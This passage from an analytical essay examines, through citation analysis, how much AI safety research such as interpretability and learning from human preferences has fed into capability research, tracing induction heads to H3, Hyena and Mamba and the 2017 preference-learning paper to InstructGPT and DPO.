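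Nguyen and Eger's counts suggest that growth could explain much of the fall. About 60% of the preprints posted in their four AI fields from 2013 to 2022 appeared in the last three years of that period. References picked at random from the full set in 2022 would have had a median age of about two years, compared with real medians of three or four. The comparison is rough, since authors also cite older papers and papers from other fields.

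Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, reject the growth explanation. They divided the mean reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers published and found that the age still fell by 10.4% in language processing, compared with 12.8% before the adjustment. This is a poor test because dividing by a number that rises as a field grows lowers the adjusted age, so a growing field would show a decline even if its references stayed the same age.

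Growth matters even more for safety references, because so much safety research is new. A low median reference age might show only that few older safety papers exist. The analyst should compare that figure with the median age of all safety papers that capability researchers could have cited at the time.

### Delayed recognition

Some papers are rarely cited for years and then attract many citations. Garfield gave examples decades ago, and Anthony van Raan later named such papers "sleeping beauties". *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) describes van Raan's three measures: how long the paper slept, how few citations it received during that time, and how many it received in the four years after it awoke. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan recalls an earlier finding that the chance of awakening from a deep sleep drops rapidly as the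 sleep gets longer.

The most extreme sleeping beauties, papers that go largely uncited for years before their citations rise sharply, often become important outside the discipline in which they were published. Similarly, a safety paper could be well known among safety researchers for years before capability researchers start citing it, and its total citation count would not show that delay. Plotting its citations from capability papers over time, per thousand capability papers published, would show the delay without mistaking growth in publishing for growing interest in the paper.

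Waiting longer before judging a paper helps, but only up to a point. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) reports that 66.7% of Italian biology papers from 2001 had been cited by the end of 2003, and 77.8% by the end of 2008. An analyst who assumed at the end of 2003 that the uncited papers would stay uncited would have been wrong about a third of them.

### What a lag shows about dependence

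A short first-citation lag is weak evidence that a capability paper depends on the safety work it cites. Researchers can add a ceremonial citation just before a deadline, while building a method on someone else's work usually takes months of experiments. But researchers at the same company may have known about the safety work long before its release, so a capability paper they publish two weeks later could still depend on it.

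Long lags are just as ambiguous. A safety method may have become useful to capability researchers only once models were larger or computing was cheaper. Or the capability researchers may have developed the method themselves, found the old safety paper while writing up, and cited it as a precedent. The removal test can help if the capability paper contains a specific equation or component that also appears in the safety paper, though even then the match could be a coincidence. A long gap without citations also doesn't prove that nobody used the work, since authors may stop citing a method once it is common knowledge.

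Nguyen and Eger found that references with Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label were 0.8 years younger than average. The label is also given to references used for comparison, often recent competing work, so this finding doesn't necessarily show that researchers depend most on recent work.

Dates are better for ruling out dependence than for showing it. If a capability paper's method was public before the first version of the safety paper, the method can't have come from that paper unless the capability researchers had seen an earlier draft or heard about the work from the people doing it.

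## What the largest measured case found: interpretability research in language processing

Nobody appears to have published a study of how capability papers cite the safety literature as a whole. Bibliometric studies of safety research mostly cover the field itself. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, mapped co-authorship, keywords and citation metrics for safety publications from 1995 to mid-2025.

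The closest large measurement covers interpretability research in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Critics had complained that interpretability papers rarely help anyone build a better model. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues tested this complaint in *From Insights to Actions* (2024), using citation data, a survey and a reading of several hundred papers. If the critics are right, interpretability research would have done little to speed up capability research, which might reassure someone worried about capability externalities.

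### How the study worked

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. Authors submit each paper to a track, and 477 of the papers came from the interpretability and analysis track, which both conferences have had since 2020. Mosbach and colleagues then used Semantic Scholar to collect the works that the 9,248 papers cite and the works that cite them, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations. Most of the papers in the graph came from other venues and had no track, so a classifier assigned them one based on their titles and abstracts. The team also surveyed 138 people who work in NLP, and two of its members labelled the themes of 556 papers by hand.

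The 477 papers overlap only partly with safety research. Mosbach and colleagues include any work that aims to deepen understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. Many such papers would count as safety papers under a loose rule, but a study of how much grammar a model has learned may not have been intended as safety research. Only 21 of the 138 survey respondents listed safety among their research areas. Among the citing papers, any that isn't about interpretability counts as "outside," whether it presents a method for reducing social bias or one for raising accuracy. The study therefore measures how interpretability research affects the rest of NLP, only part of which is capability research.

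The starting set also leaves out many of the places where safety researchers publish interpretability work. It has no papers from ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, although DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled 657 papers from those conferences between 2019 and 2026 as safety work on interpretability. It also has no papers from BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpretability, and no posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Anthropic's website. Mosbach and colleagues reply that survey respondents named some of this work as an influence. Those answers help identify important papers, but they don't supply the missing citations. The results are therefore least informative about interpretability research with a safety motive.

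### Who cites interpretability papers

A few famous papers can dominate a subfield's average, so Mosbach and colleagues compared subfields using the citation success index. This is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. Suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 5 and 9 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 4 and 30. The interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, so the index is 56%, even though the translation papers average more than twice as many citations.

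For real papers from 2023, the index for interpretability against machine translation was 57.1%. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models scored higher than interpretability that year. So a typical interpretability paper receives slightly more citations than a typical NLP paper, but those citations could all come from other interpretability researchers.

According to the classifier's labels, most citations of interpretability papers come from outside the subfield. The classifier is fairly weak, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1 across all its labels, although many of its mistakes involved papers that could have fitted either track.

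Mosbach and colleagues also checked how well the classifier recognises interpretability papers in particular, but the figures they report are inconsistent. On the 556 hand-labelled papers, they give 488 correct answers, a precision of 1.0 and a sensitivity of 0.42. They also state that 50 of the 556 were interpretability papers, in which case those rates would produce 29 errors, not 68. The figures would be consistent if Mosbach and colleagues accidentally swapped precision and sensitivity, and the classifier found all 50 interpretability papers but wrongly added 68 others. Those wrong additions would make the share of outside citations look too small. The figures would also be consistent if 68 of the supposed outside papers were interpretability papers that the classifier missed, which would make the share look too large.

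The main finding holds without the classifier. Among ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks, interpretability papers received 2,283 citations, of which 846 (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers. Interpretability ranks near the middle of the tracks for how much it cites itself.

The known tracks also allow a rough version of the observed-to-expected ratio. Interpretability papers make up 477 of the 6,994 papers with a track label, or 6.8%. Papers in the large language model track, probably the nearest thing in these data to capability research, gave 11.2% of their 723 references to interpretability papers, a ratio of about 1.6. For sentiment analysis, the task of detecting opinions and emotions in text, the share was 1.3% and the ratio about 0.2. These ratios don't adjust for the age of the papers, and the first is based on only 83 citing papers. Still, large language model papers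 seem to cite interpretability research more than its share of the labeled papers would predict.

Mosbach and colleagues also measured betweenness centrality, or how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. If the only shortest chain between papers X and Y runs through Z, then Z scores 1 for that pair. If there are two shortest chains and Z is on only one of them, Z scores a half. Z's centrality is its average score over all pairs. The median for interpretability papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the median for the large language model track, 1.95 × 10⁻⁷.

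Mosbach and colleagues take a high centrality score to mean that more information passes through a paper. That seems too generous, because every citation in a chain can be ceremonial. An interpretability paper that examines a popular model will cite the paper that introduced it. If a paper on reasoning then mentions the interpretability paper in its introduction, the interpretability paper may link the other two, even if nobody used its findings. The correlation between centrality and citation count was only 0.33, so centrality does add information about a paper's position in the network, but it can't show that later work depended on the paper.

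### What the citing papers took

Semantic Scholar also labels each citation as background, use of a method or comparison of results. The leading interpretability papers were cited most often as background, then for methods, then for results. But the most cited ACL and EMNLP papers overall received mostly methods citations.

This contrast is weaker evidence about interpretability than it seems, because the most cited papers overall are mainly popular datasets, models and methods, which people cite because they use them. A fairer comparison would be with ordinary papers from other tracks. Background citations may also be the norm in the wider field. *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (2025) used a language model to classify 70,000 citation contexts from psychology, medicine and computer science. Citations in computer science tended to reveal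 no impact of the cited work, except in more recent papers.

To look beyond background citations, Mosbach and colleagues took the ten most cited interpretability papers and found 456 outside papers with a "highly influential" citation to at least one of them. Over 33% of the 456 proposed new methods, and Mosbach and colleagues present these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't influence improvements to models.

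They may be right about some of these papers, but the percentage is weak evidence. It is the share of the 456 papers that propose a method, which is common in this field. Among the 50 most cited outside papers, 32% did so, nearly the same share. The coders also worked from titles and abstracts, which rarely explain how a particular reference contributed to a method. Nobody checked whether the methods would still work without the interpretability research.

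The example papers differ in how much they bear on capability. One group proposes methods for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Many cite an analysis by Sewon Min and colleagues of what such examples contribute. If a method depends on that analysis and makes models more accurate, it is a full capability externality. Another group proposes ways to reduce bias and cites datasets that test models for stereotypes. Those datasets may be essential to the papers' results, but the methods are meant to make models fairer, so these papers provide little evidence about capability.

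### Whether leading papers depend on interpretability

Mosbach and colleagues then examined the 50 most cited outside papers. These often cite interpretability work, and 22 have a "highly influential" citation to at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential outside work acknowledges interpretability findings but is "likely not driven by them".

22 out of 50 may not be a low number. Suppose each leading paper has seven highly influential references, and 7% of the work it could build on is interpretability research. If the references were spread across subfields in proportion to size, the chance that at least one of the seven would be an interpretability paper is 1 − 0.93⁷, or about 40%, which would give 20 papers out of 50. The seven is a guess, and a different number would change the result, but any subfield of this size could easily get 22.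 Concluding that leading papers neglect interpretability in particular would require the same count for translation, dialogue and the other tracks, which Mosbach and colleagues don't report.

Errors in the influence label could make the count too high or too low. Some of the 22 papers may only compare their results with those of an interpretability paper, and some of the 28 may depend on one without having the label.

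A list of the 50 most cited papers also favours older work. Mosbach and colleagues' examples of leading outside papers are HotpotQA (a 2018 set of questions), BART (a 2020 language model) and prefix-tuning (a 2021 method for adapting models to new tasks). The number of interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, so most of that research appeared too late to affect HotpotQA or BART.

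The inference is therefore plausible for many of the 28 papers, partly because building a dataset of questions hardly requires interpretability findings. It is unclear whether it holds for the other 22. An analyst could probably find out in a week or two by applying the removal test to each one, which would be more informative than any further statistic from the graph.

### What researchers said

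When asked directly, most survey respondents agreed that progress in NLP from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not that it would have been impossible. "Slower" could mean by a week or by three years, and the survey didn't define "progress", so respondents had to decide what counted.

Other answers suggest an influence that citations could easily miss. Among respondents who don't work on interpretability, 60% said it gives them research ideas, and 65% said it changes how they think about what models can and can't do. Only nine of the 138 respondents said it doesn't affect their work. A researcher who has gradually changed their mind about what models can do may have no particular paper to cite. Pandey and colleagues similarly found that authors named works that had inspired them but that their papers barely credited.

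The respondents weren't a random sample. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and its title showed that it was about interpretability. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents. Only 27 respondents were industry researchers and five were full professors, so the survey may have reached few of the people who decide how to build the largest models.

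Selection probably made the answers more favourable, because outsiders with no interest in interpretability had little reason to spend 12 minutes on the survey. Enthusiasm among people close to the field does not explain the bias. Respondents who work on interpretability, read more of it or use its concepts more often rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better, or that outsiders may see only its best papers.

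Respondents also rated interpretability's importance to particular kinds of work, with 72% calling it very important for research on bias and 63% for reasoning. Engineering of large language models came last, with 31% saying interpretability is not important for it. Yet the large language model track cites interpretability papers at a higher rate than expected. This may be partly because the track includes much besides engineering, but the rate would also be high if many of those citations were ceremonial.

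### Practical uptake since 2024

The study concluded that interpretability has "a great impact on NLP", but two of its authors, Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, later helped write a less positive assessment. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026), a position paper at ICML 2026, describes the impact found in 2024 as "predominantly conceptual" and adds that most citations don't credit interpretability with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. A companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), describes interpretability's practical influence on later machine learning work as limited.

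Both readings rest on the same evidence from 2024. The newer one seems closer to that evidence, given how many of the citations were background, but it also goes slightly beyond the data, because labels for background, methods and results can't show whether a citation credits a change in how someone trained a model.

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights inform or guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability. This standard is stricter than the removal test because it requires counterfactual influence, not just dependence. They regard the successes they list as a relatively small fraction of the literature. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. The share would probably be higher among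 interpretability papers in general, because authors who submit to such a workshop are presumably trying to be useful.

Some of the successes are clear capability gains. In one case, researchers used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model, to find harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data. The robot achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. In another, interpretability findings led to representation finetuning, a method for adapting language models. Orgad and colleagues also credit an interpretability discovery with directly influencing the design of Mamba. Testing that claim would require a close reading of the Mamba paper.

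Interpretability researchers themselves turned findings from their field into representation finetuning, a better way to adapt models. That counts as a capability externality, but it isn't evidence that capability researchers elsewhere rely on interpretability papers. Much the same team later produced AxBench, a test in which prompting and ordinary fine-tuning often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. According to Orgad and colleagues, people whose priority is building better models would need decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives, and for many lines of research there is none.

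Huang, Zhang and Wong (2026) are more optimistic in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which surveys ways to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to improve alignment, capability and efficiency. The survey is a good place to look for citation chains worth reading, but a collection of promising uses can't show how common they are.

The newest measurement covers the conferences missing from Mosbach and colleagues' starting set. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods and 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete downstream impact. These percentages are quite uncertain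 because the model was checked against human answers on only 25 randomly chosen questions, of which it matched 22.

The 76% measures what authors say about their own papers, and discussing an impact was enough to count. A paper can describe a use for its method that nobody takes up, so the figure doesn't conflict with the more pessimistic view of Orgad and colleagues.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, and just over half had used them to debug models. The sample is small, and people who found the methods useful were probably more likely to reply. But citation analysis can easily miss this influence on debugging, because an engineer who fixes a model with an interpretability tool may never write a paper about it.

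## Two citation chains read closely: induction heads and learning from human preferences

Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of induction heads, an interpretability result, with influencing Mamba, but researchers still disagree about whether it made models more capable. Nobody disputes that capability researchers use a method developed by safety researchers to train models on human preferences, but safety and capability research are harder to separate in that case.

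### What an induction head does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, whose attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has already mentioned "Ada Lovelace", these heads make the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

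This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each token, so "Lovelace" contains information about "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the second head uses that information to attend to "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that looser versions of the same mechanism might explain most in-context learning, a model's tendency to predict better as it reads more of a text. They analysed 34 transformers and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. They describe their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models. A later test supports part of the proposal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*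 (2025) reports the effect of disabling every induction head in three models working on an artificial prediction task. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest, with three billion parameters, did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

The induction heads paper counts as a safety paper even under a strict rule, because it presents reverse-engineering models as a possible way to address their safety problems.

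### H3: a borrowed test and a diagnosis

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size:

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the summary and *y*ᵢ is the output. The model learns the matrices **A**, **B**, **C** and **D** in training. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

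In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why and designed a layer called H3 to fix the problem. They cite the induction heads paper in their introduction, in the section that motivates the layer, and in two appendices. In the introduction, they say they use tasks "proposed as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers", and in an appendix they describe their tasks as inspired by the same paper.

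There are two tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears in a sequence, followed by some token. The marker appears again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it before. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a key, such as "a", and has to give the matching value. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two-layer models, including two older state space designs:

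| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (older design) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older design) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across a sequence. They built H3 to supply both:

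output = **Q** ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V**)

**Q**, **K** and **V** are three projections of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. Suppose the sequence contains "a 3". The shift component delays **K** by one step so information about "a" lines up with "3", and the first multiplication lets "3" through because "a" came before it. The diagonal component stores the "3". When "a" appears again, multiplying by **Q** releases it. This is close to what a pair of attention heads does in an induction circuit.

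H3 also predicted real text better than the two older designs. Its perplexity on a standard collection of web text was 21.0 (lower is better), compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for those designs and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6.

The removal test gives a less clear result than the table. H3's equation comes from earlier state space models and from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute and that Fu and colleagues also name as an inspiration. Fu and colleagues borrowed the induction head task but changed it. Olsson and colleagues tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, whereas the H3 task always uses the same marker. Associative recall is older, and Fu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others.

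Without the induction heads paper, the associative recall task alone could have pointed to the same two missing abilities, but less persuasively, because the older models got most of its answers right. The citation rates as "inspiring" on the four-level rubric because a specific idea prompted a specific design choice. A coder who considers the diagnosis one of the citing paper's main results could defend a rating of "load-bearing".

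The induction heads paper came out in March 2022, and H3 followed in late December, less than ten months later. The lag would be about three months if measured from the induction heads paper's September preprint.

### Hyena: the tests become a design tool

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hyena, an operator that includes H3 as a special case. Hyena alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the whole preceding sequence.

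Two of their citations of the induction heads paper are ceremonial. One supports the remark that attention seems to use only a small part of its capacity for language, and the other refers vaguely to "other mechanisms" behind in-context learning. The most important citation describes the tasks that guided the design as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and it also credits three other papers.

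Poli and colleagues relied heavily on such tasks. They used associative recall to choose among several ways of building the convolutions, then tested the resulting model, Hyena, on sequences of 131,000 tokens. Hyena got 97.2% right, while none of the other models that fitted in memory reached 3%. But they took associative recall from H3 and older work, and their printed examples of benchmark tasks include recall, counting and arithmetic, but not the induction head task. The citation is inspiring, and the induction heads paper was one of several influences.

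A blog post about Hyena, *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, raises the possibility of a closer link. In it, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues explain that Hyena also uses short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it, and that attention-free models do worse at in-context learning without something like them. They add that "a similar idea" appeared in the induction heads paper, where a variant called the smeared key let even a one-layer transformer form induction heads.

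Hyena probably did not depend on the cited work for its short convolutions. The citation's wording suggests only that they parallel the smeared key, and H3's shift component already did much the same job. Poli and colleagues also describe a version of the technique in RWKV, an architecture from a different team.

### Mamba: a named source of intuition

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) gives induction heads more prominence than either earlier paper. Gu and Dao write that they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, selective copying and induction heads. Both tasks are running examples in the section motivating the design and appear again in the experiments.

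Their diagnosis is that earlier state space models treat every token the same way. The matrices that update the summary are fixed, so the model can't decide from a token's content whether to store it. Gu and Dao made some of these quantities depend on the current token. In the simplest case, the summary *h* then follows

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ

where *g*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token *x*ₜ. If *g*ₜ is close to 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory. If it is close to 1, the token replaces what was there.

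In an ablation on selective copying, the Mamba architecture scored 56.4% with an older state space layer and 99.8% with the new one. On the induction heads task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and answered perfectly on sequences of about a million. None of the other methods worked beyond twice its training length.

Orgad and colleagues are partly right that the discovery directly influenced Mamba. Gu and Dao credit the task and connect it to a specific design choice, so the citation counts as inspiring. But "directly" is too strong, because selective copying, which they trace to a 2019 paper, exposes the same flaw and provides the ablation. Mamba's update rule also resembles the gates of much older recurrent networks, and the block that contains it is a modified H3 block. H3 is therefore a load-bearing citation for Mamba, unlike the induction heads paper.

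H3, Hyena and Mamba are not three independent cases of uptake, because one circle of researchers found the induction heads paper useful and kept using it. Tri Dao co-wrote all three papers, and Daniel Fu and Christopher Ré co-wrote the first two.

Later papers can also credit a safety paper with work that began earlier. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) attributes the associative recall task to Olsson and colleagues, although H3 cites a 2016 source for it and researchers were using versions of it by 2014. An analyst who relied on that attribution would wrongly trace a whole line of architecture tests to a safety paper.

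### Which part of Mamba does the recalling

Later experiments let us check whether the borrowed diagnosis produced models that can do what induction heads do. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a harder version of associative recall, with 32 pairs to remember and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, compared with ten in the original H3 test.

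On the hard version, the best attention model gave the right answer a probability of 100%, and the best Mamba model gave it 90.3%. Hyena gave it 29.9% and H3 only 1.8%, even though H3 had scored nearly perfectly on the easy version.

Arora and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to see which parts carried the information. In Mamba, a short convolution links each key to its value, and the state space component only retrieves the result. When they shortened the convolution to a single token, Mamba failed to learn the task at all. Extending it to two tokens greatly improved accuracy.

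This is the best evidence that the work on induction heads actually influenced Mamba's design. H3's shift component, which Gu and Dao describe as an ordinary local convolution, was added to supply an ability that the tests had shown to be missing. Mamba kept a convolution of that kind, and it is essential for recall. A short convolution isn't sufficient, however, since Hyena has one too. The RWKV team also used a similar trick, which suggests that people could have arrived at the idea from other starting points.

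### Hybrid layers in leading models

By 2026, designs like H3 had reached leading models, at least among those whose developers publish the design. The American chip company Nvidia builds its Nemotron 3 models from a mixture of Mamba and attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion. The larger model matches other leading open models in accuracy and generates text up to five times as fast.

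Two Chinese families use close relatives of Mamba. As *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Qwen3.5 has three layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention, and Kimi Linear replaces most of its attention layers with a similar design. Gated DeltaNet is based on Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, according to *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026). It stores pairs of keys and values in a matrix **S**, which it updates at each step:

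**S**ₜ = αₜ**S**ₜ₋₁(**I** − βₜ**k**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ) + βₜ**v**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ

The factor αₜ decays the matrix's old contents, and βₜ controls how strongly the new value **v**ₜ overwrites what the matrix stored for the key **k**ₜ. The overwriting part comes from a separate line of work that goes back to Widrow and Hoff in 1960.

Pure state space models have not displaced attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares models with about a billion parameters on mathematics, code and question answering. Pure Mamba-2 did worse than a transformer on all three, while a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer did better on all three. Some hybrids save more memory by limiting their attention layers to a window of recent tokens, as *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes.

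The companies behind the strongest closed models don't disclose their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how widely these layers are used. But the line of work that cites the induction heads paper has reached large, widely used systems. This doesn't establish how much credit the paper deserves for that success, and its share shrinks with every later contribution.

### The argument over publishing

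H3's citations alarmed some safety researchers, and in 2023 two of them set out when people should publish interpretability findings. They thought that most advances in capability had come from broad insights and trial and error, and very few from studying the insides of particular networks. They didn't find this especially reassuring, since interpretability might have contributed little only because it wasn't yet good enough. If a finding had high potential to advance capabilities, they suggested showing it to a few trusted people first.

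After reading the Mamba paper, one of the two researchers became more worried. This researcher now considered the work on state space models the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capability externalities, and was less confident in an earlier argument that such advances were very unlikely to improve leading models. The researcher still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because people had studied models on toy tasks long before and Mamba's experiments didn't use the main measurements from the induction heads paper.

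Another reader objected that state space models could have reached the same point without any interpretability research, and that "inspired by" is not a quantity. The objection is fair. A statement of inspiration doesn't show whether the work saved its readers a week or two years. That doesn't mean the effect was zero, and even a small speed-up matters more now that hybrid models have spread.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) makes the strongest claim for induction heads, which is that their discovery "led to better state space models". It names H3 and Based, a later architecture that combines short convolutions with linear attention. H3 predicted text better than earlier state space models, so "better" is justified, but "led to" goes beyond what Fu and colleagues wrote. Potts also co-authored the study in which H3 almost completely failed at recall.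 Based did very well in that study's experiments, and associative recall informed its design, but that task is older than the discovery of induction heads.

The papers support a modest version of this link. People who want interpretability to look useful and people who fear its side effects both have a reason to overstate it. The induction heads paper gave one group of researchers a good argument for caring about recall and a test that made the weakness of existing models obvious. That group was already working on state space models and knew of an older test that showed the same weakness less clearly. The paper probably sped up the work a little, but the citations can't show by how much.

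### Learning from human preferences

The other chain begins with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four co-authors, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, published in June 2017. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing, and for many tasks nobody can write down a good formula for it. Christiano and his co-authors had people watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. They trained a second network, the reward model, to score behaviour in a way that predicted those choices, and then trained the system to get high scores.

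If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P(first preferred) = exp(*r*₁) ÷ [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)].

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) connects the difficulty of specifying rewards to concerns that AI systems will pursue goals their designers didn't intend. It also presents its method as a way to make reinforcement learning work on more tasks. An analyst could reasonably class it as dual-purpose.

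The paper's formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, and the paper acknowledges that its basic approach is the same as in earlier work by Riad Akrour and others. Its contribution was to make that approach work with deep networks on much harder problems, including Atari games and simulated robots, while people judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour.

#### From robots to chatbots

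OpenAI researchers soon applied the method to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and others, used it to change the style of text and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and others, improved the summaries until people often preferred them to ones written by humans. In 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

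| Work | How it credits the 2017 paper | Authors shared with it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and others, 2019 | Directly | 3 | Load-bearing |
| Stiennon and others, 2020 | Directly | 2 | Load-bearing |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Directly, but takes its procedure from the two papers above | 2 | Load-bearing |
| Direct preference optimisation, 2023 | Directly, but starts from the 2019 version of the method | 0 | Load-bearing |
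| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Only through intermediaries | 0 | No citation to code |

The first three are easy to code. Each trains a reward model on people's comparisons and then uses it to train a language model, so none of these papers would exist without that procedure. Yet Semantic Scholar's rule could not label any of the three citations "highly influential", because each paper shares authors with the 2017 one. An analyst who counted only labelled citations would miss the papers that extended the method from simulated robots to chatbots.

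It is less clear that these three are capability papers. InstructGPT's stated aim is to align language models with what their users want, so under a strict rule much of the chain is safety research citing safety research. OpenAI later used the method in a product, announcing in November 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT. A search for direct citations of the 2017 paper might miss this most famous use of its idea.

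#### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and his colleagues at Stanford, none of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper, developed direct preference optimisation (DPO). It trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

They started from the usual procedure for language models, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the best possible model under that procedure is

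π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*,*y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*).

Here π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*,*y*) = β log[π(*y*|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

Calculating *Z*(*x*) would take an impractical amount of computation, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula for preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so the *Z*(*x*) terms cancel. The remaining formula uses only probabilities that the two models can supply, so the team could train the language model directly on people's choices.

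DPO removes two large parts of the 2017 method but keeps the formula that links rewards to choices. Its derivation requires that formula, which makes the citation essential, although a strict coder might credit the formula to Bradley and Terry and the rest to the 2019 paper. Unlike InstructGPT, DPO is an example of outsiders adopting the idea.

#### Reasoning models

The citation chain is less direct for reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. The first version of the DeepSeek-R1 report, from January 2025, doesn't cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and his co-authors. It takes its training algorithm from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath*, which cites InstructGPT for parts of the standard procedure. InstructGPT cites the 2017 paper, which is therefore three citations away from the R1 report.

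The missing citation seems reasonable here. DeepSeek's main finding was that a model could learn to reason from rewards that a program calculates, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek added reward models based on human preferences only later, to make the finished model more helpful and less harmful in general use. R1 inherited much of its training set-up from work on preferences, but the finding about reasoning would stand without those reward models.

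#### Christiano's view and his critics'

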